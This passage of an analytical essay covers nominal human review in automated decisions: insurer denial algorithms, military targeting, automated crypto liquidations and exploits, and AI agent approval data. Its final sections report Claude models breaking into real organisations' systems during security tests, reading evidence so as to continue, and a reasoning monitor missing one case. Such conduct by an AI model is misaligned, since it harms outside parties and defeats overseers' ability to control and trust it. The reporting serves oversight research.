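UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or reward staff for doing so, and that medical directors make the decisions under Medicare's rules. According to naviHealth, the 1% target was one measure among several, and managers did not apply it to individual patients. But the medical directors rely on records and recommendations from case managers, and a case manager who fears for their job may never ask for the extra week. The medical director then has the authority to approve more care but lacks the information needed to judge whether the patient needs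 it.

Families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Judge John Tunheim let their contract claims proceed because the insurer's documents had promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on its internal AI Review Board and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. The order does not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, which UnitedHealth denies. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

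Appeals give some idea of how good the first decisions are. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the federal inspector general's office HHS OIG, examined requests for admission to nursing homes. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), 19 insurance groups refused 12% of these requests in June 2024. Patients and care providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. The insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all refusals, and nobody appealed 82% of them. Among appealed refusals by naviHealth, 97% were reversed, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA).

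Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted in a letter to UnitedHealthcare that the company had reversed 99.7% of appealed denials. They also wrote that insurers may have pressed employees to follow machine recommendations, although each insurer insisted that people made all final denials.

These figures cover admissions, not the length of a stay, and they don't measure how often nH Predict contributed to the decisions. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal may include new records. Still, if insurers reverse almost every denial they reconsider, their first reviews were probably hasty or poorly informed.

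### Twenty seconds per target

In *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of how the military used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers, one of whom described himself as no more than "a stamp of approval", said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

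The officers said the military had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that a target is a man would catch a mistake only if Lavender had marked a woman.

Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 names comes to about 206 hours. An hour for each would have taken 37,000 hours, or three months' work for about 75 officers. A large army could afford that, so wages are a poor explanation for the short checks. The officers said instead that commanders kept demanding more targets. An officer could also have put a name aside and returned to it the next day, whereas an air-defence crew has to act before an incoming missile lands. The people who would die if the officer was wrong had no way to appeal, and the military had little reason to expect that it would have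 to compensate their families.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful. Abraham's account rests on anonymous sources, though six of them described similar practices. Records of how long officers spent on each name could settle the dispute, but the military has not published any.

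### Thirty days for 90,000 contracts

In February 2025 Donald Trump gave US government agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, had about 90,000 contracts. Spending an hour on each would have taken about 530 people working full-time for a month.

Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", Lavingia's term for those that could be cancelled. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at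 least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research.

The VA replied that its employees review a contract several times before anyone cancels it. Lavingia admitted that the tool made mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to "run my code and do what it says". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

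The VA case is weaker evidence of nominal review than the other cases. If the VA cancelled only a few dozen of the 2,000 contracts on the list, its staff may have rejected most of the tool's suggestions, or they may not yet have considered many of them. The VA could also sign a new contract if it found that it had cancelled one by mistake, but a laboratory might lose months of work in the meantime.

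### What the law counts as real review

The longest-standing test is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

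A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023 to Uber's removal of drivers from its app over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their involvement was more than symbolic.

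A score can also determine the outcome before a reviewer sees the case. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still covers such a score when a bank employee signs the refusal. European law doesn't cover Medicare, but by the same reasoning, a forecast that staff must match to within 1% would look much like a decision.

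The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build high-risk systems. Under Article 14, they must make sure that people can oversee a system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, but the Act exempts military systems. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety rules already cover.

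California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to deny care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or another qualified professional makes the decision. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers any "software tool", so it applies even if an insurer's program isn't AI. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. However, federal law limits a state's power over Medicare Advantage and many employers' health plans.

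None of these laws sets a minimum review time, but judges can treat speed as evidence. Drozd did so under an older California rule that also required a licensed professional to decide. He reasoned that, if the allegations were true, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks better definitions will not solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect, since they accept the machine's mistakes and overrule its correct decisions. He also argues that requiring a reviewer can make matters worse, because it reassures the public and lets a government adopt a system it should have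 rejected.

Suppose officials who decide benefit claims by hand make 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 cases, and a machine would make 10,000. Legislators would refuse to let the machine decide alone, and they allow its use only because the agency promises that a person will approve every decision. But the reviewers are rushed and catch only 2% of the machine's errors, so the number of mistakes rises from 5,000 to 9,800.

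This argument is weaker if the agency would have used the machine even without the promise, because then even these poor reviewers prevent 200 mistakes. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to automate, as EASA does with airlines that want fewer pilots in the cockpit.

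Nominal review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

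The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona, followed this pattern. Uber had weakened its own safeguards, but a prosecutor concluded in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame, but was the only one to face criminal charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

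If the signatory takes the blame for a bad outcome and loses their reputation or licence, while the organisation loses little, the organisation has less reason to give that person more time to review.

### What a signature still makes possible

Defenders of sign-off can reply that even a hurried signature is better than none, because it gives patients and courts a person to question, who may have a professional licence to lose. It can also create a legal duty. The surviving claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth rest largely on promises that medical professionals, not software, would decide, or on laws requiring this. If the insurers had told customers that a computer would decide, and the law had allowed it, the patients would have had a much weaker case.

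Staff who sign decisions can also tell others what is happening, and a fully automated process would leave fewer people able to do so. The reports on PxDx, nH Predict and Lavender all relied on people who had worked with the systems.

The reply is less convincing about appeals. A doctor's signature adds little here, because a patient can appeal against a computer's decision as easily as a doctor's if the law gives them the right and someone tells them how. It may even discourage appeals by suggesting that an expert has looked at the case.

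Appeals also correct only a small share of errors. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx denial. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand, right or wrong. Even when people do appeal, the decision can come too late. The chief operating officer of a New York hospice told Ross and Herman that some dying patients face appeals lasting up to two and a half years and die before a decision.

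Holding someone accountable afterward is therefore a reasonable substitute for review when the loss is a $350 bill. It is a poor substitute when a patient has gone home too early, and it does not help someone killed in a mistaken strike.

### How to tell whether anyone is reviewing

Organisations often already have records that would show whether their reviewers actually review cases. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly counts of the PxDx cases they had handled, and naviHealth tracked how closely patients' stays matched the forecast length. A regulator or court could ask for several such measurements.

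| What to measure | What suggests nominal review |
|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | Most approvals take less time than reading the file |
| Use of the evidence | Reviewers rarely open the records behind a recommendation |
| Rate of changed decisions | Reviewers change almost nothing, although later checks find many errors |
| Errors planted as a test | Reviewers miss most of them |
| Power to refuse | Staff who disagree with the machine miss targets, lose pay or risk their jobs |
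| Results of appeals | The organisation reverses most of the decisions that people challenge |

As a first test, an outsider can divide the reviewers' total hours by the number of cases to get the longest average time they could have spent on each. The time spent on each individual case is more useful, because averages can mislead. A reviewer might spend an hour on one hard case and approve a thousand others unread.

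The rate of changed decisions is harder to interpret. Reviewers should change a share of decisions equal to

p × d + (1 − p) × f,

where f is, as before, the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. If p is 10%, d is 50% and f is 1%, they should change 5.9% of decisions. A rate of 0.1% would mean that they were catching almost nothing. But if the machine errs in only 0.01% of cases, even an excellent reviewer would change hardly any decisions. To tell these situations apart, someone has to know p. A second team can estimate it by carefully re-examining a random sample, including cases in which nobody appealed.

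Most single measures are easy to satisfy without reviewing. If a regulator required ten minutes per case, a reviewer could just leave the file open, and if it required reviewers to change 5% of decisions, they could change some at random. Errors planted in the files are harder to game, because reviewers have to look to catch them. But they don't show whether a reviewer who spots a real error dares to report it. To learn that, a regulator would need to find out what happened to the last few people who refused to sign.

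## Smart contracts and automatic liquidation

A Cigna doctor who signs denials without reading them could still stop and open a file. Some financial systems deliberately remove that option. Their designers wanted nobody to be able to hold up a payment, so they built software that moves money automatically and records each transfer in a way that is almost impossible to alter. People have put tens of billions of dollars into these systems, which shows that high stakes and irreversibility do not always keep people involved in a decision.

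### How an automatic liquidation works

A blockchain is a record of transactions stored in identical copies on many computers. These computers add entries by fixed rules, and nobody can change an old entry unless most of the network accepts the change. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pays it out when its conditions are met. Ethereum, launched in 2015, is the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, and its currency is ether.

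Smart contracts are commonly used for lending. The software can't check a borrower's income or take them to court, so the borrower first deposits collateral, property that covers the debt if they don't repay. The collateral has to be worth more than the loan, and *Liquidations* (Perez, Werner and colleagues, 2020) describes this surplus as a key safety component. The contract values the collateral using a price oracle, a service that supplies market prices to the blockchain. *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* (White) describes an attacker who forged a price update so that a small deposit appeared to be worth billions, then borrowed against it.

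Suppose someone deposits a coin worth $3,000 and borrows $2,100, and the contract lets the debt reach 80% of the coin's value. The debt hits that limit when the coin is worth $2,100 / 0.8 = $2,625, a drop of 12.5%. Below that price, anyone may repay the loan and take collateral worth slightly more than the debt, a forced sale called a liquidation. With a 5% reward, the buyer pays $2,100 and gets $2,205 worth of the coin. Traders run programs that look for such loans all day, so the sale can follow within seconds.

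The borrower keeps the $2,100 in cash and has $420 worth of the coin left, which is $105 less than without the sale. No one can reverse the sale, and the loss grows if the price recovers. At $3,000, the remaining 16% of the coin is worth $480, but without the sale the borrower would have had $900 left after repaying the loan.

Having a person phone the borrower before the collateral is sold would delay the sale. If the coin fell another 20% during the delay, it would no longer cover the loan, and the lenders would start to lose money. Ether once fell by more than 40% in a day, so waiting can easily cost more than a check would save.

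Drops this large are not rare. EconoTimes' *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)* reported that ether had fallen 12.71% in the 24 hours to the early morning of December 5, 2026, just enough to trigger the sale in the example. On Aave, a large lending service, three borrowers with about $45 million of ether were liquidated. Three more, with $297 million in total, were within about 2% of their limits.

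Each sale can also make the next one more likely. Buyers who take collateral in a falling market often resell it at once, which lowers the price and pushes other loans over their limits. *Automated Risk Management Mechanisms in DeFi Lending Protocols* (2025) cites research that treats these cascades as a basic fragility of automated lending (DeFi, or decentralized finance, means financial services built from smart contracts). A reviewer looking at one loan would probably approve the sale because the loan is over its limit, even though thousands of such correct sales together cause the damage.

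### Why people want a system that nobody can stop

Automatic liquidation is appealing partly because it avoids the cost of human review. A $50 review before the sale of collateral for a $2,100 loan would cost more than 2% of the loan. The software also runs at weekends and applies the same rules to every borrower.

Many users would reject a human reviewer even if the review were free. A reviewer who can stop mistaken payments could also block valid ones by mistake, under government pressure or for a bribe. Lenders on Aave lend to people they don't know because they expect the collateral to be sold automatically, regardless of the borrower's excuses or power. If an employee could delay the sale, lenders would have to trust that employee.

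The cost of review, c, therefore also includes the trust that users lose because a reviewer exists, a loss that occurs even in years when nothing goes wrong. This version of the cost-pressure argument doesn't depend on wages.

### The theft that Ethereum reversed

The DAO was an investment fund made of smart contracts. It had no managers, and its investors would vote on what to fund. In spring 2016 it raised ether worth about $150 million, roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence.

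Its code mistakenly sent the ether for a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. In June an attacker used a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as each payment arrived, while the balance still showed the full amount. This let the attacker take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Because the contract had followed its code exactly, some people argued that the attacker had done nothing wrong.

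The transfers should have been final, but the fund's rules required the ether to stay in a new fund for about four weeks before the attacker could spend it. Ethereum's developers used that time to write software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, and most of the network adopted the software on July 20. Such a change of rules, called a hard fork, splits a blockchain if some users refuse it. Some did, and their version, in which the attacker kept the ether, still runs as Ethereum Classic.

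Elem and Talmon (2026) use the case in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* to argue that even an "immutable" record depends on collective decisions when enough is at stake. That is true, but few victims can count on being rescued. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled the code behind a set of digital wallets and locked up ether worth about $150 million. The owners asked for a similar rescue, but the Ethereum community turned them down.

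### Ether sold for nothing

MakerDAO, a lender on Ethereum, liquidated its loans by auctioning the collateral. Anyone could bid, and competition was supposed to keep prices fair.

On March 12, 2020, as markets fell around the world at the start of the pandemic, ether lost more than 40% of its value. So many people tried to trade that the network became congested and transaction fees jumped. Most of the automated bidders had not been set up to pay such high fees, so their bids didn't get through. A few bidders whose bids did get through faced no competition and won about $8.3 million of ether with bids of zero.

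Borrowers who had expected to pay a 13% penalty instead lost all their collateral. MakerDAO ended up more than $5 million short and covered the gap by creating and selling new voting tokens. That September, token holders voted against compensating the borrowers.

Anyone could have seen, without special skill, that a bid of zero was wrong. A reviewer could have stopped the bids, but so could a minimum price written into the auction in advance, which would not have slowed the other sales. MakerDAO's first fix was to extend the time allowed for a competing bid from ten minutes to six hours. This was safer when the network was congested, but it left the lender exposed to falling prices for longer.

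### Seven days to fix a known error

Compound, another lending service, rewards its users with COMP, a token that also gives them votes on changes to the software. At the end of September 2021, an update those voters had approved went live with code that essentially used "greater than" where it needed "greater than or equal to". The contract began offering some users far too many tokens.

Developers found the error within hours but had no quick way to fix it. Compound had given a small group the power to pause borrowing and some other functions, but not these payouts. Any other change took seven days: two to review the proposal, three to vote and two more before it took effect. Meanwhile, anyone could trigger a function that added funds to the faulty contract, and a few days later somebody did. In all, the error put roughly $150 million at risk. Compound's founder could only ask people to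 return the money, and some of them did.

The delay gave users time to read a change and withdraw their deposits if they disliked it, which protected them from a developer or voting majority that might try to rob them. But the people who reviewed the update missed the error, and the delay then stopped them from correcting it. Deposits and loans stayed safe, so the loss fell on Compound's stock of rewards and on token holders, whose tokens had become less scarce.

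### October 10, 2025

The largest wave of automatic liquidations so far came after Donald Trump threatened new 100% tariffs on Chinese goods. Within 24 hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions held by about 1.6 million traders. That figure is the size of the positions, not the amount the traders lost. At tenfold leverage, for example, traders put up $1.9 billion of their own money to hold $19 billion of positions.

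Most of these positions were perpetual futures, which are price bets with no end date. One trader's gain is another's loss, so the exchange has to collect from the losers to pay the winners. It closes a losing position before the trader's collateral runs out. If prices move too fast for that, the exchange draws on an insurance fund, and if the fund is not enough, it closes some winning positions. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes this last step as a public rule that spreads losses among the winners. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that several major exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, used it that day.

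The exchanges use a formula to choose whose positions to close. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) explains that most of them multiply a trader's percentage profit by the trader's leverage and start with the highest score. A trader with a 50% profit at a leverage of ten scores 5, so the exchange closes their position before that of a trader with a 100% profit at a leverage of three, who scores 3. The paper cites an estimate that exchanges with this kind of queue handle 95% of trading in perpetual futures.

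Closing positions automatically can hurt a trader who has made no mistake. Suppose a company owns $1 million of ether and bets $1 million on a fall in its price, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the exchange closes the bet halfway through a crash and ether then drops another 20%, the company loses $200,000 that the bet would have covered. Without the rule that closed the bet, the exchange might have been unable to pay anybody. A person deciding case by case might have spared the company, but not in the minutes available, and every trader would have argued for an exception.

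Binance had valued certain collateral at the price on its own market, where a token meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents while it traded close to a dollar elsewhere. Because Binance is a company rather than a smart contract, it could repair some of the damage afterward, and it paid about $283 million to customers harmed by this and similar failures.

### Larger failures in 2026

On March 10, 2026, the software that supplies prices to Aave got one wrong. The risk firm LlamaRisk reports in *Post-Mortem* that a newly installed automated tool set the price of one kind of ether token about 2.85% too low, which triggered about $26.6 million of liquidations. In the earlier example, an error of that size would trigger the sale of a borrower's coin that was really worth $2,700, safely above the limit. LlamaRisk noticed the error within minutes, but the sales had already happened.

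A much bigger loss followed on April 18, when a bridge run by the company Kelp accepted a forged message. A bridge is a system for moving tokens between blockchains. According to Guavy's *Aave Reports on Bridge Exploit Incident and Comprehensive Recovery Efforts*, the bridge released 116,500 unbacked tokens called rsETH. The attacker deposited rsETH on Aave as collateral and borrowed genuine ether tokens. Aave's contracts worked as intended, since they had no way to detect that the collateral was worthless. An emergency group did not freeze ether borrowing until nearly seven hours after the reserves ran out. LlamaRisk estimated that Aave was left with $124 million to $230 million of bad debt.

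Then, on October 29, an attacker emptied several of Binance's hot wallets. *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* (White, 2026) explains that exchanges keep most customers' money in cold wallets, whose keys are offline, and a smaller part in hot wallets, which are online so that withdrawals can go out automatically. This is close to the basic rule that people should control large sums and software should handle routine payments. But although each routine payment was small, the hot wallets together held billions of dollars. The theft, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, came to $6.3 billion, the largest in the history of cryptocurrency.

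Much of the loss turned out to be reversible, because the companies that issued some of the tokens could freeze them. Tether and Circle, which issue stablecoins (tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar), froze about $2.4 billion on the first day, by White's count. Binance then used its own money to replace most of what customers had lost, according to The Straits Times' *Binance resumes bitcoin, ether withdrawals after covering bulk of stolen US$6.3 billion* (2026). Binance also says it has won a worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi (DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*), though a court order cannot move bitcoin without the thief's keys.

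The thief tried to use Aave to get around the freezes, depositing $60 million of a stablecoin that Tether could freeze and borrowing about $45 million of an ether token that nobody could freeze. About 40 minutes later, Aave's emergency group stopped new deposits and borrowing in nearly 300 pools of assets. 品傳媒's *幣安駭案波及DeFi Aave解凍V3、V4市場 USDT等9資產暫停作抵押* (2026) reports that liquidations continued during Aave's freeze, which lasted more than ten hours, but borrowers could not add collateral to protect themselves. They could still repay their loans if they had the money.

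### What an emergency brake costs

These services added ways for people to step in when something goes badly wrong, but none of them went back to having a person approve each loan or sale.

In Baum and Laux's terms, a multi-signature wallet is a gate, because it releases money only if several people sign, for instance four out of seven. An emergency pause is a switch, because payments continue until somebody uses it. A time delay is also a kind of switch, since people learn of a change and can object or leave before it takes effect. Votes usually govern the rules rather than single payments, although participants in some blockchains have voted on what to do with stolen money.

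Elem and Talmon compared these controls using 52 closely documented interventions. A small group of keyholders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes, while an appointed council took 60 to 90 minutes and votes took days or weeks. Suppose a service holds $500 million, has a 2% chance of an attack each year and would lose $1 million a minute until someone stopped the attack.

| Who can stop the payments | Time taken | Loss in an attack | Average loss per year |
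|---|---|---|---|
| A few keyholders | 30 minutes | $30 million | $0.6 million |
| A council | 75 minutes | $75 million | $1.5 million |
| A vote | 3 days | $500 million (everything) | $10 million |

The keyholders save $0.9 million a year compared with the council, but the council is the better choice if users' distrust of the keyholders loses the service more than that in business. Elem and Talmon's model includes the same costs and the disruption that a pause causes to everyone else, but they admit that nobody can measure the cost of distrust with much confidence. Response times also don't help if nobody notices the attack. In 2022 it took six days to detect the theft of $625 million from Ronin, a blockchain built for a game.

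Speed isn't the only factor in containing losses, either. In the same 52 cases, councils contained a larger share of the losses than keyholders did (54% compared with 38%), though only nine of the cases involved a council. Some attacks finish in a single transaction, so a pause can only prevent a second attack.

People who hold the keys can also be fooled. In February 2025 attackers tampered with the web page that the exchange Bybit used to approve large transfers from a multi-signature wallet. The signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, but it gave the attackers control of about $1.5 billion of ether. The signers had the authority to refuse and enough time to check, but their review was nominal because the information they saw was false. Aave now keeps the names of new members of its emergency group secret to make them harder to target, so depositors can't find out who has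 the power to freeze their money.

Votes have a different weakness, which is that someone can buy enough voting power to win. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, describes how someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens for a blockchain in decline, won a vote, and took control of two applications that held $9.5 million. Other people limited the loss to $1.8 million by pausing that blockchain and Cosmos Hub, a larger one linked to it, for about a day.

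Votes work better for deciding what to do after an attack. In May 2025 thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The operators of Sui's computers froze $162 million of it by refusing to process the thieves' transactions. They then held a vote on whether to take the money back, and 90.9% of the voting power was in favour. It was sensible to freeze the money quickly, since a freeze can be undone, and to use the slower vote for the irreversible step of taking it back.

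Some designers tried to reduce distrust by giving emergency powers an end date. Balancer, a trading service, set its power to pause pools to expire after a fixed period, so that users would eventually not have to trust anyone. When an attacker found a flaw in November 2025, Balancer could contain the loss in its newer pools by pausing them, but its power to pause the older ones had expired, and the attacker drained them.

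Since the April theft, Aave's advisers have looked for safeguards that work without human action. LeoDex's *Aave deploys four-layer risk framework after $292M April exploit* describes a proposal for "Freeze Guardians", programs that would close a market automatically when they detect trouble. They would have acted in far less than seven hours. But the faulty price in March also came from an automated safety tool, so Freeze Guardians could close a healthy market because of a bad reading, and borrowers might be unable to add collateral until people stepped in. A user in *rsETH incident* (2026), a discussion on Aave's forum, suggested capping how much anyone can borrow within a set period. Small loans would still go through at once, but a thief would need hours to take a large sum, which would give people time to notice.

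### Whose money is at risk

People chose to forgo human review of irreversible transfers worth millions of dollars, often because they preferred to have no reviewer. High stakes therefore do not always keep people involved in a decision.

However, these users mostly risked their own money. The borrower with the $3,000 coin could read the terms, keep a larger cushion or stay away, whereas DiJuana Davis had no such choice about the system that cancelled her family's insurance. A person's willingness to risk losing $900 for a quick loan is little evidence of whether an agency would take a similar risk with someone else's operation. Lost money can also be replaced if somebody is willing and able to pay, as Binance was.

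As the services have grown, the distinction between risking one's own money and risking other people's has become less clear. Aave's depositors had agreed to its rules, but few of them could have judged the security of a bridge that another company ran. Many people now use these services through a company that invests for them. Review and emergency controls have tended to return where a mistake would harm many customers. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with fairly small changes.

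Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to use circuit breakers and limits on what a system may do. These services did adopt them, but often only after losses in an attack had shown where they were needed. StakeWise, a service that lost money in the attack on Balancer, used emergency keys to recover $20.7 million by destroying tokens in the thief's wallet and issuing new ones. But its team then began a vote on giving up the power to do so again.

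## What AI agents are allowed to do without review

A smart contract follows rules written in advance, but an AI agent works out its own steps. An agent asked to fix a fault on a website may read files, run programs, change the code and put the new version online. Whoever sets up the agent has to decide which of these steps need a person's approval.

### A million actions

The best evidence on how people make this choice comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file or sending a message) from the service other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude rated the calls for risk and autonomy, and judged whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. Anthropic also studied sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, where it could follow a piece of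 work from start to finish.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, and 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's main explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If each approval took 30 seconds, a task with a thousand steps would need more than eight hours of a person's time.

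Users also approved fewer actions as they gained experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had replaced a gate (approving actions beforehand) with a switch (stopping the agent while it works). This works well for most code, which a programmer can test and change back, but not for irreversible actions.

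### What the totals leave out

The 73% is an upper limit. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A person can also be involved without seeing an action before it takes effect. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, in ways Anthropic cannot see.

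The 0.8% of calls judged irreversible includes routine actions, such as emailing a customer, so it doesn't measure how many actions are dangerous. It is also a share of calls rather than tasks. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Anthropic also judged each call in isolation, so it could not see the combined effect of a series of small actions.

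Claude's risk ratings are debatable too. On a 1-to-10 scale, it gave an average of 2.2 to a group of calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit on their own and 3.6 to a group that put bug fixes on live websites, even though a bad fix is usually easier to reverse than a bad trade. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest calls were tests.

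The published totals also do not show whether people reviewed the irreversible actions. About 27% of calls had no person involved, and under 1% appeared irreversible, so people could have been involved in all of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample or in none of them. Anthropic found only a few types of task that combined high risk with high autonomy. These data cover one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

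### Approving almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests that people examine a single important choice more carefully than small, repeated ones.

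Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to measure how many dangerous actions people catch. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an AI system that checks each action blocked 89% of them. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

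By these results, a hurried person adds little once the AI check is in place. The testers had blocked only six, or 5%, of the 116 commands the AI missed. Suppose an approval takes 50 cents' worth of a programmer's time and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Without the AI check, human approval is worth its cost when a dangerous command would do more than about $37,000 of damage. Adding the AI check raises that threshold to about $880,000.

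The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Reviewers did better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). One group approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task and stopped the other 60%. If reviewers stop 60%, the threshold without an AI check is only about $8,400. A second group wrote permission rules in advance and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them, although the mix of actions was different.

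On August 14, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, an AI check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. This added a check for many users, because 25% of sessions had been starting with every approval request switched off.

OpenAI had introduced a similar system in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where an agent can do little damage. The other 720 would once have needed a person's approval. A second AI approved 713 of them and blocked seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the blocks, so only three actions reached a person. If each approval takes 30 seconds, people spend a minute and a half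 on approvals instead of six hours.

In OpenAI's tests, the second AI blocked about 90% of simulated cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by deleting something it could not restore. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the second AI does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

### When an agent misjudges the stakes

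Both companies save human attention by sorting actions by likely harm. This works only if the sorting is right, and several Claude models have been badly wrong about the harm they could do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

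In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records. A third model stopped when it realised the systems were real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns from points in the same case.

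Breaking into a simulated database harms nobody, so L is zero. If the agents had needed to ask for approval only when they thought the stakes were high, Mythos 5 would probably never have asked. Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the systems were real, it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

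A separate AI check can catch an agent's mistake if it does not make the same one. Anthropic found that auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

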